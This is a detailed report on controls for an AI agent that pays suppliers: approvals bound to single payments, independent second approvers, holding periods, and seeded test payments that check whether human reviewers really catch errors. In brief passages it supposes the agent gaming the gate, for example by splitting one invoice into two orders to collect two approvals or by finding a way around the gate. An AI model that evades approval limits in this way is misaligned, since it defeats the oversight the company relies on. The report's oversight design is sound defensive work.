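A single-use approval doesn't stop the agent from preparing two orders for one invoice and getting an approval for each. To prevent this, the payment service should add up everything paid or pending against an invoice, including payments employees made by hand, and block any order that would take the total above the amount owed. This check allows payment in instalments, but it won't catch a supplier that bills twice under different invoice numbers, so a reviewer still has to look at possible duplicates.

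### The EU rule on amount and payee

EU law requires a similar link between a payment and the payer's consent, called dynamic linking. It applies when a bank uses strong customer authentication, which checks a payer's identity using at least two separate kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. The regulation's chapter on *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* says that the payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either one invalidates the code.

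The bank also has to protect the information shown to the payer from tampering. A code tied to the right order is of little use if the payer's screen shows a different order. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit through a transfer whose approvers believed they were authorising something else.

For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, which answers a question from the Central Bank of Malta, says this includes every account number in the file, even if there are thousands, and that changing, adding or deleting any of them must invalidate the code.

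A code tied only to a batch's total and list of payees would remain valid if someone swapped the amounts of two payments. For example, if a batch pays Marlow Castings $240,000 and another supplier $2,400, swapping those amounts changes neither the total nor the list. The company's own fingerprint should therefore include the amount for each payee.

The law firm Ashurst expects the EU and UK authentication rules to apply when an AI agent starts a payment for someone. The EU is replacing its payments legislation, and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the new texts on 29 October (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Member states will have 21 months to write the new directive into national law once it takes effect, according to Arthur Cox, another law firm.

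None of this governs the $240,000 transfer, which is a dollar payment through FedNow, but the company can adopt the same principle. The link guarantees only that the approved amount goes to the approved account, so if a thief controls the account ending 7730 and the reviewer approves it, the thief still receives the $240,000.

### How much a second approver can add

A second approver must also agree before the money leaves. Suppose each approver misses 25% of errors, slightly worse than the one in five assumed so far. If their mistakes are independent, 6.25% of errors (0.25 × 0.25) get past both. If they both miss the same errors, 25% still get past.

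The table shows these two extremes and two cases in between. It assumes that a second review costs $7, made up of three minutes of work at $60 an hour and a 2% chance of a $200 false refusal. As before, 1 request in 200 is wrong and the company recovers half of a mistaken payment.

| Share of the first approver's misses that the second also misses | Errors that pass both | Wrong payments released a year, out of 75 | A second review pays for itself above |
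|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (independent) | 6.25% | 4.7 | $14,900 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 9.4 | $22,400 |
| 71% | 17.8% | 13.3 | $38,800 |
| 100% (fully dependent) | 25% | 18.8 | Never |

The 71% comes from hospitals, where two nurses often check a high-risk medicine before giving it to a patient. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with a double check and 2.98 with a single check. The second check therefore left about 71% of the errors, and the researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered to patients. Some of those errors may have happened after the check, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often a second approver would miss the same mistake.

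Other hospital evidence on double-checking is no stronger. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found that double-checking reduced the risk of a missed dose by 30%, although prescriptions that get a second check may differ from others in ways that also affect the risk. The same paper cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review had not defined independent checking or measured whether nurses did it, so double-checking may have seemed ineffective because many of the checks were done poorly.

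*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* explains how a second check can fail. Some nurses verify the details separately, while others merely confirm what a colleague has just told them, and the written record can look the same in both cases. Nurses also skip or rush the check when they are busy, they keep being interrupted, no colleague is free or the risk seems low. The same conditions could easily arise in a payments department at its busiest. A second check can also make each person feel less responsible, because each expects the other to catch any mistake.

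### Citigroup's $81 trillion error

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that a payments employee missed the error, as did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it at the start of the next business day.

A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the mistake 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later. The bank called it an inputting error and said such a large transaction would not have gone through anyway, according to Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*. Fortune reported that the bank also said there was "no impact to the bank or our client".

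Citigroup reported the 2024 error to the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency as a "near miss" (CNBC's *Another 'near miss'*). The bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year, according to a report cited in Lang's *Bank error in your favor* (2025).

The amount was almost 290 billion times too large, so catching the error did not require a more expert reviewer. A simple rule that blocks any credit above a set limit would have stopped it. The first two people were handling the transaction itself, while the third caught the error by noticing its effect on the balances.

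Two people who approve a payment from the same screen will both miss any error the screen doesn't reveal. Suppose that 15 of every 100 wrong payments have such an error. One reviewer misses all 15, plus 10 of the other 85, for a total of 25. A second approver using the same screen catches nearly all of those 10 but none of the 15, so about 16 wrong payments still get through. Adding more approvers would never bring the number below 15. Citibank's Revlon payment had this problem, since all three people who handled it misunderstood the same setting.

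### Making the second approval independent

The second approver should work from different evidence than the reviewer, who relies on the documents. For the $240,000 payment, the obvious choice is the colleague who calls the supplier, Marlow Castings. That colleague types the account number the supplier gives on the call into an empty field, without first seeing the number on the order, and the payment service then compares the two numbers. The company has to make the call anyway, so the second approval adds only a few minutes of work.

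The colleague should also give the final approval on the bank's own website, if the bank offers this. The bank's screen shows the order it received, so it can reveal a mistake in the company's software that the company's own screen would repeat. Approving there also makes the second approval part of the security procedure agreed with the bank, which helped decide who bore the loss in *Choice Escrow*.

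Neither approver should see the other's decision or comments before making their own. The reviewer shouldn't choose the second approver, because people under pressure will pick whoever says yes fastest. The clerk who entered the new account number and the manager who told the agent to pay can't fill either role. In a small finance team, these rules may leave nobody available on some days, and the payment then has to wait.

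The company must also protect the list of approvers, because an intruder with an administrator's login could add a fake second approver and use it immediately. The Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) proposes that a "trusted person" approve transfers above ₹50,000 by customers who are disabled or at least 70, and that any change of trusted person take effect only after 24 hours. The company could impose the same delay on changes to its approvers and notify all existing approvers of each change.

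### When banks delay payments

Several countries have introduced or proposed holding periods, mainly to protect people whom a fraudster has persuaded to send money.

UK banks have been able to delay suspicious payments for longer since 30 October 2024, by up to a further 72 hours according to the law firm CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer by the end of the business day after it receives the order. If it receives an order on Monday, it has until the end of Tuesday to find those grounds and can then hold the payment until the end of Friday.

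The regulator adds that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious. A bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide, such as the police or the recipient's bank. Once it has established that the payment should go ahead, it must send the money without waiting for the four days to run out.

Honest payers can lose money or time when a bank makes this mistake. The bank must cover any interest and late-payment charges that result directly from the delay, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. Some firms told the regulator that a delay could also confuse a merchant, who might assume the customer had cancelled and keep the goods, then receive the money days later.

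The UK rule would do little for the invented company even if it paid in sterling. Larger businesses can agree with their bank that the rule won't apply to them. The rule also covers only suspected fraud by someone else, so a bank couldn't use it to hold a payment just because the company's agent had misplaced a decimal point.

Since 15 October 2025, seven major retail banks in Singapore have held or rejected digital transfers that would take more than half of an account's balance out within 24 hours, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). The rule applies to accounts with at least S$50,000. If a customer with S$100,000 sends S$30,000 in the morning and tries to send S$25,000 in the afternoon, the bank will hold the afternoon transfer for 24 hours or reject it. The customer can cancel a transfer while it is held.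 Otherwise, the bank releases the money after the 24 hours.

The association warned customers to expect delays to legitimate payments and plan ahead for urgent ones, such as share purchases. Standing instructions and payments to recognised billing organisations are exempt, and a customer in a hurry can verify a held transfer with the bank. But customers can't approve a recipient in advance, and a transfer to their own account at another bank may also be held, because the sending bank can't see who owns that account (the association's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining*, 2025). Fintech News Singapore reported that people complained about this in letters to The Straits Times.

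The association says that banks' security measures prevented S$78 million in scam losses in the first seven months of 2025. That was before the new rule began, so the figure isn't evidence that the 24-hour hold works. The rule also covers only personal accounts, and its trigger would suit a company poorly because a $240,000 payment to a thief could easily be less than half of the operating account's balance.

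In a discussion paper, the Reserve Bank of India has proposed a shorter delay that would apply whether or not anyone suspects fraud. Transfers of ₹10,000 or more by individuals and some small businesses would wait one hour, during which the payer could cancel for any reason. Merchant payments would be exempt. Payments above ₹10,000 make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost, so the threshold would cover nearly all the losses while leaving many small payments instant.

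Payers could skip the wait by putting a recipient on an approved list. The central bank acknowledges that a fraudster could persuade a victim to do that. It also notes that changing banks' systems would cost money and that the delay could confuse customers who are used to instant transfers.

In the United States, a House bill introduced in June would let banks place extended holds on suspicious cheques and wire transfers, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks* (2026).

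### A holding period in the company's own software

A hold has value only if somebody might notice a problem before it ends. Suppose that, after the phone call, the chance that the $240,000 payment is wrong has fallen to 1 in 1,000, and that the company would lose $120,000 if it were. If there is a one in four chance that someone would spot the error overnight, the hold is worth

0.001 × $120,000 × 0.25 = $30.

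In this invented example, holding the payment overnight costs nothing if it still arrives by the deadline, but once interest is running at $80 a day, the hold costs more than it is worth. The company can hold most of its supplier payments for free by having the agent submit them a day earlier.

The payment service should send notices about the payment when the hold begins, so that someone is more likely to spot a problem. One notice can go to the employee who deals with Marlow Castings. Another can go to a contact at the supplier who was on file before the bank details changed. It should go by text message or post, because a thief may be reading the supplier's email. These notices could expose an error that the phone call missed, or a dishonest employee who recorded a call that never took place.

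Anyone in the finance department should be able to cancel a payment during the hold without giving a reason, since a wrong cancellation usually causes only a short delay. Restarting a cancelled payment should require a new approval. The agent must not be able to shorten the hold or delete the notices.

If an employee clicks "cancel" just as the hold ends, the screen might show "cancelled" while the order is on its way to the bank. To prevent this, the service should keep a single status for each payment and allow it to change from "held" to either "cancelled" or "sending", but never both. If the cancellation comes too late, the screen should show this immediately so the employee can call the bank.

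If nobody cancels the payment, the service can release it at the end of the hold. Unanswered requests expire unpaid, but this payment can go ahead because a reviewer has already approved it. Before sending the order, the service should check the supplier's record again and stop if anything relevant has changed since the approval.

### What the $240,000 payment needs

The $240,000 payment should have all three safeguards. The company should tie every approval to one payment, whatever the amount, because the software costs almost nothing to run once built. The company should also protect the 340 payments that skip the gate against changes and duplicates in the same way, using the program's own release record in place of a reviewer's approval.

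The payment is also far above the amount at which a second approval saves more than it costs, even if the second approver does no better than the nurses. An overnight hold is worth adding because the invoice leaves time for one. The times below are invented.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | The request enters the queue, and a colleague calls Marlow Castings. |
| 2:25 p.m. | The supplier reads out its account number. The colleague types it in, and it matches the order. |
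| 2:30 p.m. | The reviewer approves. The service ties the approval to the order, starts the hold and sends the notices. |
| 10:00 a.m., next business day | The hold ends. The service checks the order and the supplier's record, marks the approval as used and sends the order to the bank. |
| 10:05 a.m. | The colleague compares the account number on the bank's screen with the one from the call and gives the second approval. |
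| 10:06 a.m. | The bank confirms the payment. If no confirmation arrives, the service asks about the reference and does not send a new order. |

If the colleague is away at 10:05, the order waits unpaid at the bank. The company must cancel it there before sending a replacement, or the colleague could return to find two pending orders for the same invoice.

If the payment is already late, the company should drop the hold before any other safeguard. It should always keep the phone call, because that is the only step in this sequence where the company checks with the supplier that the account is its own before the reviewer approves.

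## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

All of these safeguards depend on a reviewer who reads the request, and a manager can't tell from the approval log whether anyone does. Even perfect reviewers at the invented company would approve almost every request, so 299 approvals and one refusal in a week could result from a good agent or an inattentive reviewer.

The log doesn't show which errors got through, either. A supplier whose money went to a thief will complain, perhaps after several weeks, but a supplier who received the same payment twice may say nothing.

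### When an approval counts as human review

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes a way to settle the question with evidence. Hsu formerly headed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The draft describes a standard document for each agent a financial firm uses, stating what the agent may do, in what setting, how independently and under which controls. It sorts actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to undo, and lists moving funds as irreversible.

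The draft also has five levels of independence, from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. An agent counts as T2 only if the approval log shows real review, with reviewers taking time, sometimes changing a proposal and sometimes rejecting one. If they approve by reflex, the agent is T3, whatever the software settings require. (The 340 daily payments that skip the invented company's gate couldn't count as T2 on any evidence, because nobody approves them.)

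The evidence for T2 includes approval times, edits, refusals, what the screen showed and the quality of a sample of reviews. It also includes a test in which someone plants wrong proposals, which can't take effect even if approved, to see whether reviewers catch them. The firm has to gather this evidence from its own reviewers, because an outside laboratory can't show how they behave at work.

Refusals and edits are weak evidence of whether reviewers catch errors when the agent is accurate, because even careful reviewers will rarely refuse anything. Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answer. However, the draft sets no pass mark. Hsu and colleagues also list as an open question whether such tests predict how people handle unusual cases in real operations.

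### How many tests are enough

The company's reviewers get about one real error every three working days. That is about nine in 30 working days, which is too few to reliably measure the share they catch.

Seeded test payments are deliberately wrong requests that the company places in the queue and blocks from execution. Two a day give 60 tests in 30 working days. If reviewers have a miss rate of *m*, the chance that they catch all 60 is (1 − *m*)^60, which falls to 5% when *m* is 4.9%. If they do catch all 60, the company can be 95% confident that their miss rate is below about 5%.

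| Misses in 60 tests | Measured miss rate | The true rate is probably below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 5% | 12.4% |
| 6 | 10% | 18.8% |
| 12 | 20% | 30.4% |

Reviewers who miss one error in five, the rate assumed in most of the earlier examples, would miss about 12 of the 60 errors, so the tests would identify them quickly.

These limits apply to the team's average on the errors the company planted. If three reviewers share the tests equally, each gets 20, and a perfect score rules out only a miss rate above 14%. If the company plants five kinds of error equally often, each kind gets 12 tests, and a perfect score on one kind rules out only a miss rate above 22%. Learning much about one reviewer or one kind of error will take several months.

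Two tests a day, at about five minutes each including phone calls, cost around $2,500 a year in staff time. Lowering the miss rate by one percentage point would save about $19,000 a year if the average payment is $50,000 and the company recovers half of what it loses.

### People miss more when errors are rare

Psychologists have studied a similar problem for two decades by asking people to search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each was between searches in which about half the images contained a target and searches in which few did, most often 2% to 5%. Earlier experiments had found that making targets rare could, by itself, raise the share of targets people missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

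When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer that nothing was there, which at a payment gate would mean approving the transfer. They showed no consistent loss of ability to tell a target from something harmless. The shift may be smaller than reported, because small studies found larger shifts than big ones, which can mean that weaker results went unpublished. Few of the experiments tested target rates below 1%, and the company's rate is 0.5%. Breast screening in North America also has a rate below 1%, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

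Reading a payment request is also different from searching a picture. In the closest experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, people compared photographs of strangers' faces, which is a little like comparing two account numbers. They missed a larger share of mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they learned after each answer whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people instead labelled more things as targets when targets became rare. Payment reviewers get little feedback, and much of it is probably complaints from suppliers whose correct payments they held up. These experiments don't show how strongly the rarity of errors affects payment reviewers, so the company has to measure it.

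### Can test payments improve detection as well?

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes, and each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary images. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that each contained a target, detection of the targets in the ordinary images rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

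The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. In an earlier experiment with 160 students, people got better at finding a target that appeared often in the extra images, but no better at finding one that never appeared in them. In another experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen planted most, which may explain the difference. A company that planted only duplicate invoices might therefore train its reviewers to spot duplicates without making them any better at catching changed account numbers.

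The students also saw planted targets far more often than payment reviewers would. Their detection rate rose to 74.4% when one image in four was a plant, but only about one request in 31 would be a plant at the invented company. Two tests a day may be enough to measure the miss rate but not to lower it much.

An experiment modelled on breast screening was less encouraging. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) told participants that they had added many images containing a target, which raised the share with targets from 4% to 44%. They compared this with having two people read every image. In the more realistic of two versions, the added images led people to find more targets but also raise more false alarms, without convincingly improving their ability to distinguish images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

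A payments department might still welcome that result. Suppose the tests made reviewers more suspicious, so that the share of errors they missed fell by 5.7 percentage points (the gain in the student experiment), but the share of correct payments they refused rose by 1 point. Each year, the company would avoid about four false approvals, saving about $107,000 after recoveries, and add 149 false refusals, costing about $30,000.

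The studies appear to disagree about feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" when people got feedback after every answer, while Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback on planted targets, especially missed ones. This is probably because feedback on every answer mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, whereas feedback on planted targets reminds people that errors exist. The gate should explain each test as soon as the reviewer decides, and it shouldn't congratulate reviewers on routine approvals.

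### What airports learned from false threat images

For years, many airports have tested their screeners with software that adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message saying that it was a test. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass an exam before they return to the job if they fall below a minimum score.

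For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 X-ray images with planted threats. Screeners there had been catching 88% of the planted threats. But 34% of the images looked unrealistic, for example because a gun passed through another object or lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray and only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

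The 88% therefore probably overstates the share of real weapons the screeners would find. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who score well also do better on a separate certification test. A payment test can be unrealistic in the same way. Reviewers would easily catch a $9 million invoice from a supplier nobody has heard of, so the company would learn little from their high score about how well they catch real errors.

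In the US, the main problem was record-keeping. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the auditor that works for Congress, found that airports' data on planted images were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because staff had no automatic way to upload the data. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, had not analysed the results nationally.

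The TSA also tested screeners by sending people through checkpoints with hidden prohibited items. In 2015 it concluded that earlier results from one of these programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates were probably too high, and it hired a contractor to run independent tests. The hypothetical company should have someone outside the payments team, such as an internal auditor, run its tests, because a manager whose own performance depends on the score has a reason to plant easy errors.

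### Planting a wrong payment

The tester can build each test from a real past payment and change one thing, so that everything else looks ordinary.

| Planted error | How to build it | What counts as catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed account | Replace the account number and show a recent change made after an email | The phone call produces the old number, and the reviewer refuses |
| Duplicate | Present a paid invoice again under a slightly different number | The reviewer refuses or asks about the earlier payment |
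| Wrong amount | Turn 2.400,00 euros into $240,000 | The reviewer refuses or asks about the amount |
| Similar name | Change one word of the supplier's legal name | The reviewer refuses or asks about the name |
| Unrequested payment | Leave the invoice out of the employee's instruction | The reviewer refuses or asks who requested it |

When a test changes a supplier's account number, someone working with the tester should play the supplier, since a call about a payment that doesn't exist would alarm a real one. The phone number on the screen should reach this person, who reads out the old account number. This also tests the colleague who makes the call. Every few months, an experienced reviewer who isn't taking the tests should look through a sample of them and mark any that seem fake.

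The company must make sure that no test payment can execute, even when a reviewer approves it. One software flag is too little protection, because a single bug could ignore it. The payment service can add several independent blocks:

- It creates the test itself and records that it is a test where neither the reviewers nor the agent can see.
- It signs any approval of a test with a separate key, which the release step does not accept.
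- It uses the number of an account that the company owns, so the money would stay with the company if everything else failed.
- It keeps the test out of the ledger, the supplier database, the running totals and the notices to suppliers.
- It compares the day's tests with the bank's list of payments every evening.

Before the tests begin, staff should approve several on purpose and confirm that nothing reaches the bank.

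The service should place the tests at random times and vary the number, with an average of two a day. If reviewers knew there were always two, they could relax after finding both. Half the tests will fall in the busiest hour, because half the requests do. A few should come late in a long session, since coding-agent users caught fewer dangerous commands after dozens of prompts. Tests that expire unread don't count as passes or misses.

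### Treating reviewers fairly

Reviewers should know that the tests exist, why the company runs them and who sees the results. Only the tester and a few helpers need to know which payments are tests. The programme would not stay secret anyway, because the gate reveals each test after the reviewer's decision.

Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against using such tests punitively. The statistics support this, because a manager who disciplined the worst scorer in each round would often be punishing bad luck. In a test with 20 errors, a reviewer whose true miss rate is 10% will miss four or more about 13% of the time. In a team of three such reviewers, at least one will do that badly in about a third of test rounds.

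The TSA takes screeners off a duty as soon as they fail a live test and retrains them before they return. When a reviewer misses one test payment, a short conversation about what the screen showed is more proportionate. Repeated misses should lead to training and fewer payments to review. If several reviewers miss the same kind of error, the company should check whether the screen is at fault before blaming them. Logging a phone call that never took place is misconduct, and the company should treat it separately.

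Rewards may help reviewers catch slightly more errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal instead of equal, although rarity affected their searches more than reward did. The company should recognise reviewers for catching test errors but never pay them per refusal, because that would encourage them to block correct payments.

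### Warning signs in the log

Between tests, very short decision times in the log are the clearest signal of which approvals to investigate. When targets are rare, people answer "nothing there" sooner and look at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Volunteers in the four-screen study took a median of 16 seconds with the shortest description, so a reviewer who approves a payment to a new supplier in six seconds almost certainly hasn't read the request. A run of approvals a few seconds apart is equally suspicious.

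A gradual fall in one reviewer's decision times can come from practice as well as rushing. To help tell which, the tester can compare decision times for the tests the reviewer caught and the ones they missed. If the missed ones were much quicker, the reviewer is probably rushing. If the times were similar, the reviewer looked and didn't see the problem, and a longer look at the same screen may not help. A long decision time is weak evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have opened the request and stepped away.

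A refusal rate near zero is stronger evidence of a problem when it covers more requests. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors and never refuse a correct payment. They would have a 30% chance of refusing nothing in a week of 300 requests, but less than a 1% chance over four weeks. A month without a refusal therefore calls for an investigation. The tester should also count questions and phone calls, because reviewers at this gate can't edit a payment and a good question is often the first sign that somebody read it. The tester should leave refusals of test payments out of the count.

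Comparing reviewers with each other takes more test results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found that some differences between people predict who will miss rare targets. But if one reviewer misses two tests out of 20 and another misses six, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 24% of the time between two equally good reviewers. The company should therefore combine several months of results. It should also assign tests at random, because otherwise an experienced reviewer who handles all the new accounts will face the hardest tests and look worse than colleagues.

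The same caution applies to times of day. If reviewers miss more errors during the busiest hour over several months, the likely remedy is another reviewer or a more even flow of requests. If they miss more late in their sessions, shorter sessions may help.

### A staged launch

The company can run most of these tests before the agent moves any money. Hsu and colleagues' controls include shadow-mode deployment, in which a system runs alongside the existing process but its outputs don't take effect. Here the agent would prepare payments and reviewers would approve or reject them, while staff continued to pay suppliers through the existing process. All the limits in the table are invented.

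| Stage | What the agent's payments may do | Minimum time | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Nothing leaves the bank | 30 working days | At most 3 misses in 60 tests, and every block on execution works |
| Small ACH payments | Up to 20 a day, none above $5,000, all to familiar accounts and all reviewed | 20 working days | No wrong payment released, and no unexplained difference from the bank's records |
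| Limited instant payments | Up to 60 a day by FedNow, none above $50,000, all reviewed | 30 working days | At most 3 misses in another 60 tests |
| Full operation | 400 a day, of which 60 go to a reviewer | Continuing | A new round of tests every 30 working days |

A team with a true miss rate of 3% would pass the 60-test requirement about 89% of the time. A team that misses 10% of errors would pass about 14% of the time, and one that misses 20% would pass about 0.1% of the time. The requirement would sometimes delay a good team by six weeks, but that is much less harmful than launching with a bad one.

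Reviewers may behave differently in the shadow stage because they know no money is at stake, so the company repeats the tests with live payments. It starts with ACH payments because it may be able to reverse a mistaken one.

Before the first live payment, the company should also test whether the payment service works as designed when someone changes an order after approval or reuses an old approval, when a request goes unanswered, and when the connection to the bank drops during a release. Failing any of these tests should block the launch, even if the reviewers caught all 60 errors. Hsu and colleagues apply the same principle to their profiles, in which good average performance can't make up for one failed safety requirement.

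After launch, the company needs written triggers, so that nobody has to argue for a halt while payments are waiting:

- **Stop every release** if a test payment or an altered order reaches the bank, or if the agent finds a way around the gate.
- **Stop one class of payment** if a wrong payment in that class leaves the company, until the team knows why.
- **Tighten the limits** if reviewers miss four to six of the latest 60 tests.
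- **Return to the shadow stage** if they miss seven or more.

Tightening the gate should mean that the agent makes fewer payments and more of them need a second approver. Lowering the $50,000 limit would instead send more requests to reviewers who are already missing errors.

### When to test again

A passing score applies only to the combination of agent, screen and staff that was tested. In the draft by Hsu and colleagues, an agent's profile normally lapses when the firm changes the model in a way that could alter tested behaviour, removes a critical control or lets the agent take a more consequential kind of action. The profiles in their two worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts, expire after a month even if nothing changes.

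For a payment gate, the list should also include a redesigned screen, a smaller team, a new shift pattern and a large rise in requests. A new reviewer should complete 20 tests before handling payments above $50,000. After changing the agent's model, the company should also run the new agent on several hundred past invoices with known answers, because it may make mistakes that aren't in the test library.

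At two planted errors a day, a full retest takes 30 working days, and suppliers of AI models may release updates more often than that. The company could plant six a day and finish in ten days, but then nearly one request in ten would be wrong, and reviewers would probably catch a larger share of errors than they would in a normal week. It can instead delay the update, or return to the limits of an earlier stage while it collects results.

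Reviewers also need to be retested when the agent becomes more accurate. If a new model cut the error rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000, a real error would reach the reviewers about once every 33 working days. The company would lose less money, but its reviewers would have even less reason to expect an error. The seeded test payments would be almost the only wrong requests they saw.
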